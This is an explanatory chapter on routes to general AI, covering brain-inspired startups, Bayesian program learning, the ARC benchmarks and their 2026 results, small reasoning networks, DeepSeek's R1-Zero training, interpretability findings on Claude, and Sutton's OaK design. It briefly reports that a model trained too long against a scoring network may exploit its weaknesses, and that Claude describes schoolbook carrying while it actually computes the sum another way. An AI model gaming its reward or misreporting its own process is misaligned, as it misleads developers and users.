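The company Flourish is betting that the brain's learning principles are still worth finding. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reported in June that Flourish had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos. Its founders are Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who created Internet Explorer. They are setting up a laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be a basic unit of processing in the cortex. They expect a breakthrough within five years.

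Flourish wants to design new AI models rather than new chips. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* lists features of the brain that Flourish might borrow. Most neurons are not connected to most others, and a neuron fires only when its input reaches a threshold, whereas today's models do a lot of computation on every input. Flourish also plans a model that can learn continuously on consumer devices, which would address the strongest of Huyck's remaining complaints.

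Flourish says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain, and aims to cut this by more than a factor of ten. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and 30 times that is 600 watts, roughly what one such card draws. But this compares their power use, not the energy each needs to do the same work. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about 43 seconds. A person may well take longer than that to write the same answer. Training and long tasks use far more energy, but developers can spread the energy used in training over billions of requests.

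Flourish had no working model, benchmark or product to show while raising the money, according to The Next Web. To support its claim, it would have to train a brain-inspired model and an ordinary one on the same data and show that the brain-inspired model reached the same scores with much less energy, or kept learning new tasks without losing old ones.

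## Learning from a few examples: handwritten characters and the ARC puzzles

People also learn from far less experience than most neural networks do, and the strongest modern argument for hard AI starts from that difference. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, point out that a standard set of photographs for training image-recognition networks had about 1,200 examples of each kind of object, and that programs learning Atari video games typically got 900 hours of practice per game. A person can recognise a new kind of object after seeing it once and pick up a new Atari game in minutes.

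One explanation is that people start with an inductive bias that suits our world unusually well. They expect objects to keep existing, other people to want things, and unfamiliar things to be made of familiar parts. On this view, anyone who wants a machine to learn as quickly as people do should give it the same assumptions.

This version of hard AI copies how people learn rather than the steps of a skill they already have. So it avoids the main weakness of GPS, which imitated a beginner who never improved.

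### The ingredients of human learning

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, listed what they thought such a machine would need. Suppose a child is learning a video game in which a small figure crosses a river by jumping between blocks of ice:

- Intuitive physics lets the child see a figure and some solid, moving blocks instead of thousands of changing dots. Infants already expect objects to be solid and to persist.
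- Intuitive psychology lets the child learn by watching an expert. If the expert keeps steering away from a crab, the crab is probably dangerous.
- A causal model explains why the figure drowned, so the child can predict what will happen at the next river.
- Composition lets the child build a new idea, such as "ice that melts when you stand on it", from ideas that are already familiar.
- Learning to learn makes each new game easier than the last, because the child has come to expect levels, lives and a score.

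Lake and colleagues contrasted the view that learning means finding patterns that predict the right answer with the view that it means building a model that explains what the learner sees and can be used to imagine, plan and act. They thought human learning was mainly model-building, with fast pattern recognition to support it. They did not insist that designers program all of this in, because an ability that appears early in childhood could be innate or learned.

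The paper appeared in a journal in 2017 alongside replies from other researchers. In one reply, *Building Machines That Learn and Think for Themselves*, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind accepted the list of ingredients, including models of the world, but did not want designers to supply those models. They argued that people have no ready-made models of most real situations, so a machine will have to build its own with as little hand-engineering as possible. Sutton made much the same point two years later when he wrote that the contents of minds are endlessly complex.

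Some later results favour Botvinick's side. In 2021 EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, beat human testers at about half of 26 Atari games after roughly two hours of practice on each. It had no built-in ideas about objects or goals. In 2023 Lake himself, with Marco Baroni, trained a standard transformer on a long series of small made-up languages until it could combine new words about as well as people do, with some of the same mistakes. They designed the training to teach composition instead of building it into the network.

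### How Bayesian program learning reads a character

The best evidence for building in the ingredients came from handwriting. In 2015 Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum compared people and machines in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. They used Omniglot, their collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems, which includes recordings of the pen's movements as well as images.

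Their own system, Bayesian program learning (BPL), treats a character as a short program for moving a pen. It can invent a character in three steps:

1. Choose how many strokes the character has. A stroke begins when the pen touches the paper and ends when it lifts.
2. Build each stroke from a library of small movements, where the choice of each movement depends on the one before.
3. Choose where each stroke starts: at an independent point, at the beginning or end of an earlier stroke, or somewhere along one.

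A capital T, for example, is a horizontal stroke followed by a vertical one that starts halfway along it. To write a particular T, BPL runs this program with a little random wobble, stretches or tilts the result, and adds ink. The probability of the whole process is:

P(program) × P(pen movements | program) × P(image | pen movements)

BPL learned what is probable from 964 characters in 30 alphabets. To recognise a new character, it works backwards from a single image to the five programs most likely to have produced it. It then scores a second image by how likely those programs are to produce that one too:

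score = log P(second image | first image)

Suppose the first image is a plus sign. BPL gives a weight of 0.9 to a program with two crossing lines, and 0.1 to one with two right angles that touch at their corners. Another plus sign has a probability of 0.02 under the first program and 0.001 under the second. A letter T has a probability of 0.0001 under the first and 0.0002 under the second.

- Plus sign: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0181
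- T: 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.00011

The plus sign is about 165 times as likely, so BPL chooses it. Real images contain thousands of dots, which makes the probabilities far smaller and the ratios between them far larger. In one of Lake and colleagues' examples, the matching image scored −646 and two others scored −1,276 and −1,794. The scores are logarithms, so the matching image was e⁶³⁰ times as probable as the next best.

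### People, BPL and neural networks

In the main test, a person or program saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, all in someone else's handwriting. Guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time. The table also includes a later method, the prototypical network, which Lake and colleagues tested for their 2019 review.

| Learner | Errors after training on 30 alphabets | Errors after training on 5 alphabets |
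|---|---|---|
| People (no training) | 4.5% | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| BPL without learning to learn | 11.0% | – |
| BPL without composition | 14.0% | – |
| Siamese network, built for this kind of task | 8.0% | – |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |

BPL's small lead over people means little, since the 40 participants answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. Its lead over the networks matters much more, especially when training was limited to five alphabets, which is closer to what a person has seen. BPL's errors more than tripled when either composition or learning to learn was removed, so both contributed to its accuracy.

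BPL could also draw new examples of a character. When judges were shown nine drawn by people and nine drawn by BPL, they identified the machine's set 52 per cent of the time, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. The judges did no better when people and BPL invented new characters in the style of a foreign alphabet. They did slightly better, at 59 per cent, when they could watch the strokes appear, so BPL's way of drawing was close to a person's but not identical.

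The comparison with the networks was not quite even, because BPL learned from recordings of pen movements while the networks learned only from images. Lake and colleagues had also built into BPL the assumption that characters consist of strokes, which holds for every alphabet but doesn't help with recognising scooters. For BPL to learn about scooters, someone would have to write a new account of how scooters come to look as they do. Huyck makes this complaint about soft AI, and it applies equally to a system built on psychologists' ideas.

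### How general learners caught up

Researchers took up the character test enthusiastically, but many made it easier. They asked networks to tell apart characters from different alphabets, and quadrupled the number of training characters by rotating each one in quarter turns. Prototypical networks had an error rate of 4.0 per cent on that version. On the original task, their error rate was 13.7 per cent, or 6.0 per cent with the extra rotated characters.

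One network beat BPL on characters from the same alphabet, with 1.5 per cent errors. It compared two images by switching back and forth between them, and it needed both the rotated characters and randomly distorted copies. Lake and colleagues objected that most people know one or a few alphabets, not 30 alphabets in four orientations each. They also noted that no new system had attempted all five of their tasks, which included drawing new examples and inventing new characters.

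*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) answered much of the objection about data. It introduced a network that matches parts of two images and the relations between those parts, and reported perfect accuracy on the original recognition task without extra or distorted characters. The network had a helpful inductive bias, but a much more general one than BPL's. It did not need information about how people move a pen to recognize characters, and comparing parts and their relations could also help with recognizing scooters.

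### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, wanted a test of quick learning that designers could not pass by building in knowledge of one subject. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy any amount of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. Without its averages and weights, his formula comes down to:

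generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the new problems go beyond what the system has met before. Priors are what it knew at the start, and experience is what it has learned from since. If two students can solve the same new problems after one has studied three worked examples and the other 3,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs. Nobody can calculate those lengths in general, so he needed a test that held the quantities roughly constant.

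That test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Its puzzles assume only "core knowledge" that psychologists attribute to young children: objects, goals, counting and simple geometry. This overlaps with the early abilities on Lake and colleagues' list. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In this pair from the original set, 4 stands for a colour and a dot for a black square:

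```
Input      Output
4 . 4      4 . 4 . . . 4 . 4
. . .      . . . . . . . . .
. 4 .      . 4 . . . . . 4 .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . 4 . 4 . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . 4 . . . .
```

The output is three times as wide and three times as tall as the input, so it divides into nine blocks of the input's size. The top left, top right and bottom middle blocks each contain a copy of the input, and the rest are empty. The input's three coloured squares are in the same positions, so the rule may be to put a copy of the whole grid wherever the grid has a coloured square. A solver could also conclude that the copies always go in those three positions. Both rules fit this pair, but only the first fits the puzzle's other pairs.

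The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid:

```
7 . 7
7 . 7
7 7 .
```

This grid has six coloured squares, so the answer has six copies of it and 36 coloured squares in all. The solver gets no credit unless all 81 squares are right.

### The record on three versions of ARC

The original test is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has harder puzzles of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaces the puzzles with games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and a list of permitted actions, but no rules and no stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the player needs at each level with the number people needed on their first attempt. A score of 100 per cent means the player needed no more actions than people did on any level.

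| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winner of the first contest | 21% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 88% | About $4,500 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | $7.17 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Contest winner (NVARC) | 24% | $0.20 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 a puzzle |
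| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner (Fields Model) | 91.25% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | $26,098 for the whole test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning | 99.9% | $18,817 for the whole test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
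| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, keeping its reasoning | 100% | – |

Human scores depend on whether they measure one person or a group. In a study by LeGris and colleagues (2024), which *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) recommends as a robust baseline, people solved an average of 64 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2 the average was about 60 per cent, but each puzzle was solved by at least two people, at about $17 per puzzle. Machines have overtaken the average person on both tests.

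They did so quickly enough to undermine some recent arguments. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* cited language models' scores of under 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are separate abilities. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four contest teams scored above 85 per cent in the December results. These teams could not simply buy a high score with more computing, because the contest limits spending to $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

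Frieder's highly ranked entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), used a general open-weight language model to solve the puzzles. Several copies of the model each wrote programs to transform the grids and tested them on the examples. Another stage inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The entry scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Like BPL, it represents a concept as a program that explains the examples. A language model can write a program for almost anything, so it isn't limited to programs for moving a pen, as BPL was.

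### Learning the rules of a game

People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but the games were at first much harder for machines. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

Part of the problem was memory, because the official setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. The model then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The effect was still large in December, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with its reasoning preserved and 70.3 per cent without. The higher score is the fairer comparison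 with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move, but the lower one is better for comparing companies' models, because all of them run in the same setup.

Zeng and colleagues took a more human-inspired approach by having models "play like physicists". Their software had a model identify the objects in a game, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This is very close to the model-building that Lake and colleagues recommended. In July the software scored about 99 per cent on the public games using Claude models, though the researchers used a stronger model to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

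By September, GPT-6 Astra was doing something similar without that software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how it wrote down a game's workings as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. This is good evidence for what Lake and colleagues argued in the 2017 exchange, that explicit models help a learner in an unfamiliar world, and also for Botvinick and colleagues' view that designers don't have to build those models themselves.

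### How much experience counts

A defender of hard AI can reply that these scores leave out most of Chollet's formula. Developers train a language model on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, and they may also have trained it on many similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even carefully designed puzzle sets become vulnerable to this kind of training. If all that counts as experience, a model that solves a puzzle after three examples has learned far less efficiently than a child who does the same.

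This is a strong reply, but there is no agreed way to count what each learner starts with. A child also has years of seeing and handling objects, and a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill that people can, as efficiently as they can. Someone using a trained model for a new task cares how many more examples it needs, while someone deciding how to build the next model also cares how much training it needs in the first place, and people still seem to need far less.

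Small networks that train only on ARC puzzles offer a cleaner test of efficiency, because they have read no text at all.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its simpler successors

The best-known of these networks began as an imitation of the brain. In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore company, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It had 27 million adjustable weights, far fewer than a language model has, in two connected modules. One updated slowly and was supposed to plan, while the other updated quickly and handled details. The designers modelled this on how different brain regions work at different speeds. They reported that HRM scored about 40 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, higher than several well-known language models.

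The ARC Prize team examined HRM that August. They measured 32 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, then changed one part at a time to find out what produced the result:

- Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size changed the score by only about five points.
- HRM feeds its answer back in and tries to improve it. Going from no such refinement to a single round added 13 points.
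- Training only on the example pairs of the puzzles in the test, without any other puzzles, lowered the score from 41 to 31 per cent. Most of HRM's ability therefore came from fitting those particular puzzles, not from carrying over what it had learned elsewhere.

So the feature that made HRM "brain-inspired" was one of its least important. This is weak evidence against neuroscience in general, because two modules running at different speeds are a very loose copy of a brain. But it is a good reason to ask for this kind of test whenever someone credits a machine's success to its resemblance to people.

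Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal dropped the biological rationale altogether. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one small network that keeps track of the puzzle, its current answer and a kind of scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad several times, uses it to revise the answer, and repeats the process. According to ARC Prize, which gave TRM its top paper award for 2025, the network has about 7 million weights and scores about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

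Even TRM's design may not be essential. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small ordinary transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card, and it came within about a point of TRM on both tests. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a network of 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score. General-purpose learning is therefore becoming more efficient even without training on human writing.

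Hard AI's ideas have done less well here, but they have been of some use. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a program that draws on theories from cognitive science and uses no neural networks. It searches for short programs that explain a puzzle, guided by hand-written detectors for core knowledge. It solved 13.33 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC, the neural network system that won in 2025, it scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard. That is far below the best entries of 2026, but it suggests the two systems solved partly different puzzles.

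### Tests based on human cognition

Psychology can also help researchers decide what to measure, whatever kind of machine they build. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) uses research on people to divide general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition.

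They propose giving machines and people the same unseen tasks for each faculty, under the same conditions. The people should be a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A machine's result is a profile showing what share of these people it outperforms on each faculty. If a machine beat 99 per cent of them at reasoning but only 20 per cent at learning, its profile would show a weakness that a single average could hide.

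Burnell and colleagues cite Marr's distinction between what a system does and how it does it, and they test only what it does, so a machine could score well on memory without forgetting the way ACT-R does. Botvinick is a co-author, which is not inconsistent, because someone can use human abilities as the standard and still want machines to find their own way of reaching it.

However, a list of human faculties may include some that a machine doesn't need and leave out others that only machines have, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. They also found few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, so nobody can yet draw up a complete profile. They recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, so the same model can appear more or less intelligent depending on the software around it. They compare this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent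 after getting a calculator.

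## Language models: general learning from human writing

The language models that now solve ARC puzzles learned most of what they know from human writing, so it isn't obvious which strategy they fit. Their developers use one method for every subject and let the model develop its own way of thinking, as in general-purpose learning. But the model starts by imitating people, which sounds like hard AI.

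A language model imitates human writing. Most writing records the conclusions people reached but few of the steps that led there, and developers add no theory of how the writers thought. Language models therefore belong with general-purpose learning, but they are a mixed case because nearly all their early examples come from people.

### Predicting the next word

Developers train most language models in two stages. In the first, the model looks at a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training then reduces this quantity, averaged over the whole text:

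loss = −ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that the author actually wrote. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.61 when p is 0.01. Jelinek's group at IBM estimated the same kind of probability from a table of word counts, using only the two previous words. A language model uses its weights instead of a table and can use thousands of earlier words.

The loss favours imitation even where people are wrong. Suppose 90 per cent of people who write about a puzzle give the right answer and 10 per cent make the same mistake. A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and the mistake 0.01 does worse, at 0.47, because its loss is large each time a writer made the mistake. Training also favoured copying people's mistakes in DeepMind's network for predicting human Go moves.

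Good prediction can still require real ability. The best way to predict what follows "36 + 59 =" is to add the numbers, and the training loss doesn't specify how. Models get an enormous amount of practice at prediction. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3-Base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books.

### Rewarding right answers

The second stage is reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek's version works like this:

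1. The model writes 16 attempts at a problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program gives an attempt 1 point if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each attempt's score, r, with the scores of the whole group: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive A more likely, and those in attempts with a negative A less likely.

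If four of the 16 attempts are right, A is about 1.7 for each right attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. The program does not grade the reasoning, so the model can reason in any way that leads to right answers.

If every attempt at a problem fails, all the scores are the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 15.6 per cent chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in 16 attempts 93 per cent of the time. If its chance is one in 10,000, it will succeed on only about one such problem in 600. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, and in practice the first stage of training produces such a model.

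The method also needs a reliable way to check answers. Where DeepSeek had none, as with creative writing, it used another neural network to score the answers. It limited this kind of training to a few hundred steps, because a model trained for longer may learn to exploit weaknesses in the scoring network.

### R1-Zero

Between these stages, developers usually train the model on worked solutions that people have written or approved. DeepSeek skipped this step when it built R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they expected human patterns of reasoning to limit what the model could discover. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same report, adds that people's solutions often don't show the writer checking a step or reconsidering it. Newell and Simon had asked students to think aloud because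 written work left the same gap.

DeepSeek told R1-Zero to reason first and then answer, and rewarded it only for right answers and for keeping to that format. Over about 5.3 million training attempts, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. (The first version of the report gave 71.0 per cent.) When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the score reached 86.7 per cent, far above that of the average human competitor.

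R1-Zero's reasoning also grew much longer during training. The model increasingly went back over its steps and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often. Nobody had programmed these habits or shown it examples of them at that stage. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the work was "quite influential" among AI researchers.

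It is less clear that R1-Zero invented these habits. V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and on some web pages that contained answers by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this training enabled the model to produce plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. R1-Zero may therefore have learned to write "wait" from human text, and then learned from its rewards when to do so. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, began with random moves. A cleaner test would start from a model trained on text without any worked reasoning, but it would be hard to collect enough of it.

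### Why DeepSeek put human-style examples back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and the model sometimes mixed Chinese and English in a single answer. DeepSeek had trained V3-Base mostly on text in those two languages, and the reward did not favor answers that kept to one. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, which it first trained on thousands of examples in a more human style.

DeepSeek made these examples from correct solutions by R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some of the solutions as natural, conversational reasoning. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

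*DeepSeek-R1* describes the motive as mainly "product-driven", since users like reasoning that sounds like a person thinking. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 usually wrote "I". The first version of the report, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes, had also given better performance as a reason. The scores that Guo and colleagues later published for each stage only partly support this:

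| Test | R1-Zero | After the human-style examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Answering users' requests (Arena-Hard) | 53.6% | 77.0% | 92.3% |

The examples made the model much better at doing what users asked and much worse at mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples. Later training restored the AIME score, but R1 remained behind R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. R1 also went through several more rounds of training, including about 800,000 further examples, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the human style. In a narrower experiment that comes closer to isolating it, DeepSeek rewarded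 the model for reasoning in one language, and its performance fell slightly.

DeepSeek accepted this tradeoff for the reader's benefit, which is Dix's second reason for making machines human-like. Readable reasoning also helps people oversee a model. But *DeepSeek-R1* warns that R1's vivid first-person style may earn more trust than it deserves, and attributes that style mainly to the engineers' choices rather than to human-like intelligence.

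### The same answer by different steps

Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is another case of a human manner over a different process, although here nobody added the manner on purpose. The two paths that Anthropic's researchers found fit together like this:

- One path responds to the approximate size of the numbers and narrows the answer to a range. Suppose the range is 88 to 97.
- The other works like a table of single-digit sums. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
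- The only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5 is 95.

Claude described the schoolbook method: 6 and 9 make 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3, 5 and 1 make 9. It actually gets the tens digit from the estimate, without carrying, and almost nothing inside the model represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

This makes Marr's advice to study mistakes harder to apply than it sounds. A child who forgets to carry will answer 85, and so will a model that gets the last digit right but estimates ten too low. A researcher would need to test many sums to tell the two errors apart. The child should go wrong only when there is something to carry, and the wrong answers should always be too low, whereas a poor estimate could be too high or too low on any sum.

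Other parts of Claude's processing are easier to describe in human terms. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first represented Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced its representation of Texas with one of California, it answered Sacramento. When writing rhyming verse, it represented "rabbit" as a rhyme for "grab it" before starting the next line, although the researchers had expected it to compose one word at a time. When they suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

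A person might well go through the same steps in these two cases. Anthropic's methods capture only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts, so we can't judge how human its thinking is overall from its strange arithmetic or its familiar reasoning about geography.

### Proofs that people had not found

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because they were hard to check automatically. The language Lean removes that difficulty, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in it. In 2026, AI systems used Lean to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

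In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude with a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a long-standing question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

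These results show that a model trained on human writing can discover things people did not already know. The human contribution varied. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). An internal Anthropic model found the argument about invariant subspaces, and people then confirmed it.

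The proofs are much weaker evidence about whether the models think like mathematicians, just as the answer 95 doesn't show how someone added. The first version of the Riemann proof had 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without a break. Much of this seemingly inhuman length was not essential, since a version posted five days later had only 76,000 lines. The counterexample for invariant subspaces fits in an ordinary short paper.

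### Easy questions that models still miss

Models of the same generation still fail on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collects 544 such questions, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86 per cent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

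A gap of that size could arise without any deep misunderstanding. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time and makes random slips will be right five times in a row only 86 per cent of the time. People also slip on easy questions, so the fairest comparison would score them by the same rule.

The pattern of mistakes is better evidence of a difference from people. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. People learn to see long before they learn algebra, but a language model may prove a theorem and still misread a simple picture. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure the best a model can do without showing the worst. Someone choosing a model to do a job thousands of times without supervision needs to know both.

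### Sutton's objection

Sutton has argued since 2025 that language models are a dead end. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from that September, he told Patel that they predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He also said they have no goal, because predicting a token doesn't change the world, and that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say. His third objection was that they don't learn from what happens during use. If a conversation takes an unexpected turn, the model's weights stay the same.

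The complaint about goals fits the first stage of training much better than the second. R1-Zero had the goal of reaching right answers, and a program gave it feedback on whether it had succeeded. When Patel raised mathematics, Sutton accepted that models could have a goal there, but he compared mathematics to planning, in which a system works out the consequences of known rules. He thought the physical world was different because its rules have to be learned. By that standard, his objection would stand even if a model proved the Riemann hypothesis.

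The games in ARC-AGI-3 come closer, because GPT-6 Astra had to predict what would happen in them and not just what a person would say. But the games are small, artificial worlds, and the model kept what it learned in its working record, not its weights. It scored much higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which shows how much a model can do without changing its weights, but also supports Sutton's view that an agent needs to build on its own experience.

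Sutton thinks training can never cover everything because the world is always far larger than the agent, an idea he calls the "big world hypothesis". For example, a new employee has to learn what a particular client likes, which no training course could have included. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) express the idea mathematically in *The World Is Bigger!*, treating the agent as a small program that runs inside a larger computer, its world. However much the agent grows, it cannot contain everything around it. They built a test in which any agent that stops learning does worse than it could, and found that ordinary deep networks struggled to keep adapting. However, they chose a score that measures continual adaptation, so the test doesn't show how much of it a given job needs.

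Sutton regards language models as both an example of "The Bitter Lesson" and a counterexample to it. They improve with more computation, but only by absorbing more human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of built-in knowledge being surpassed.

### OaK and Oak Lab

Sutton's alternative is a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option, in reinforcement learning, is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, lists five steps by which an agent would build up its own concepts. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton illustrated the idea with a video of a baby playing with toys. Applied to a rattle, the steps might go like this:

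1. Feature construction: the agent picks out something in its experience, such as the rattle's sound.
2. Subtask: it sets itself the problem of making the sound happen again.
3. Option: by trial and error, it learns to reach, grasp and shake, and to stop when the sound comes.
4. Model: it learns what usually follows when it does this, for instance that somebody looks round.
5. Planning: when it wants attention, it uses this prediction and shakes the rattle.

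"Somebody looks round" can then become a new feature, and the cycle starts again with a more abstract problem. The agent can plan with whole actions, such as shaking the rattle, without considering every arm movement. An OaK agent would invent its own subproblems, whereas GPS, which also worked through subgoals, needed people to supply the table that connected differences to rules.

Every part of the agent would keep learning while in use. But a network that changes quickly also forgets quickly. OaK would therefore give each weight its own step size, which determines how far a single correction moves it, and adjust that step size according to how well the agent's learning carries over to new experience. The agent's knowledge of how a rattle sounds could then stay nearly fixed while its knowledge of where the rattle is changed every minute.

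Sutton wants this design to contain nothing specific to the world, and thinks its core might fit in about five pages of code. The design is a purer form of general-purpose learning than a language model. But he defends it by pointing to babies and animals, so he too is copying nature, specifically how creatures learn.

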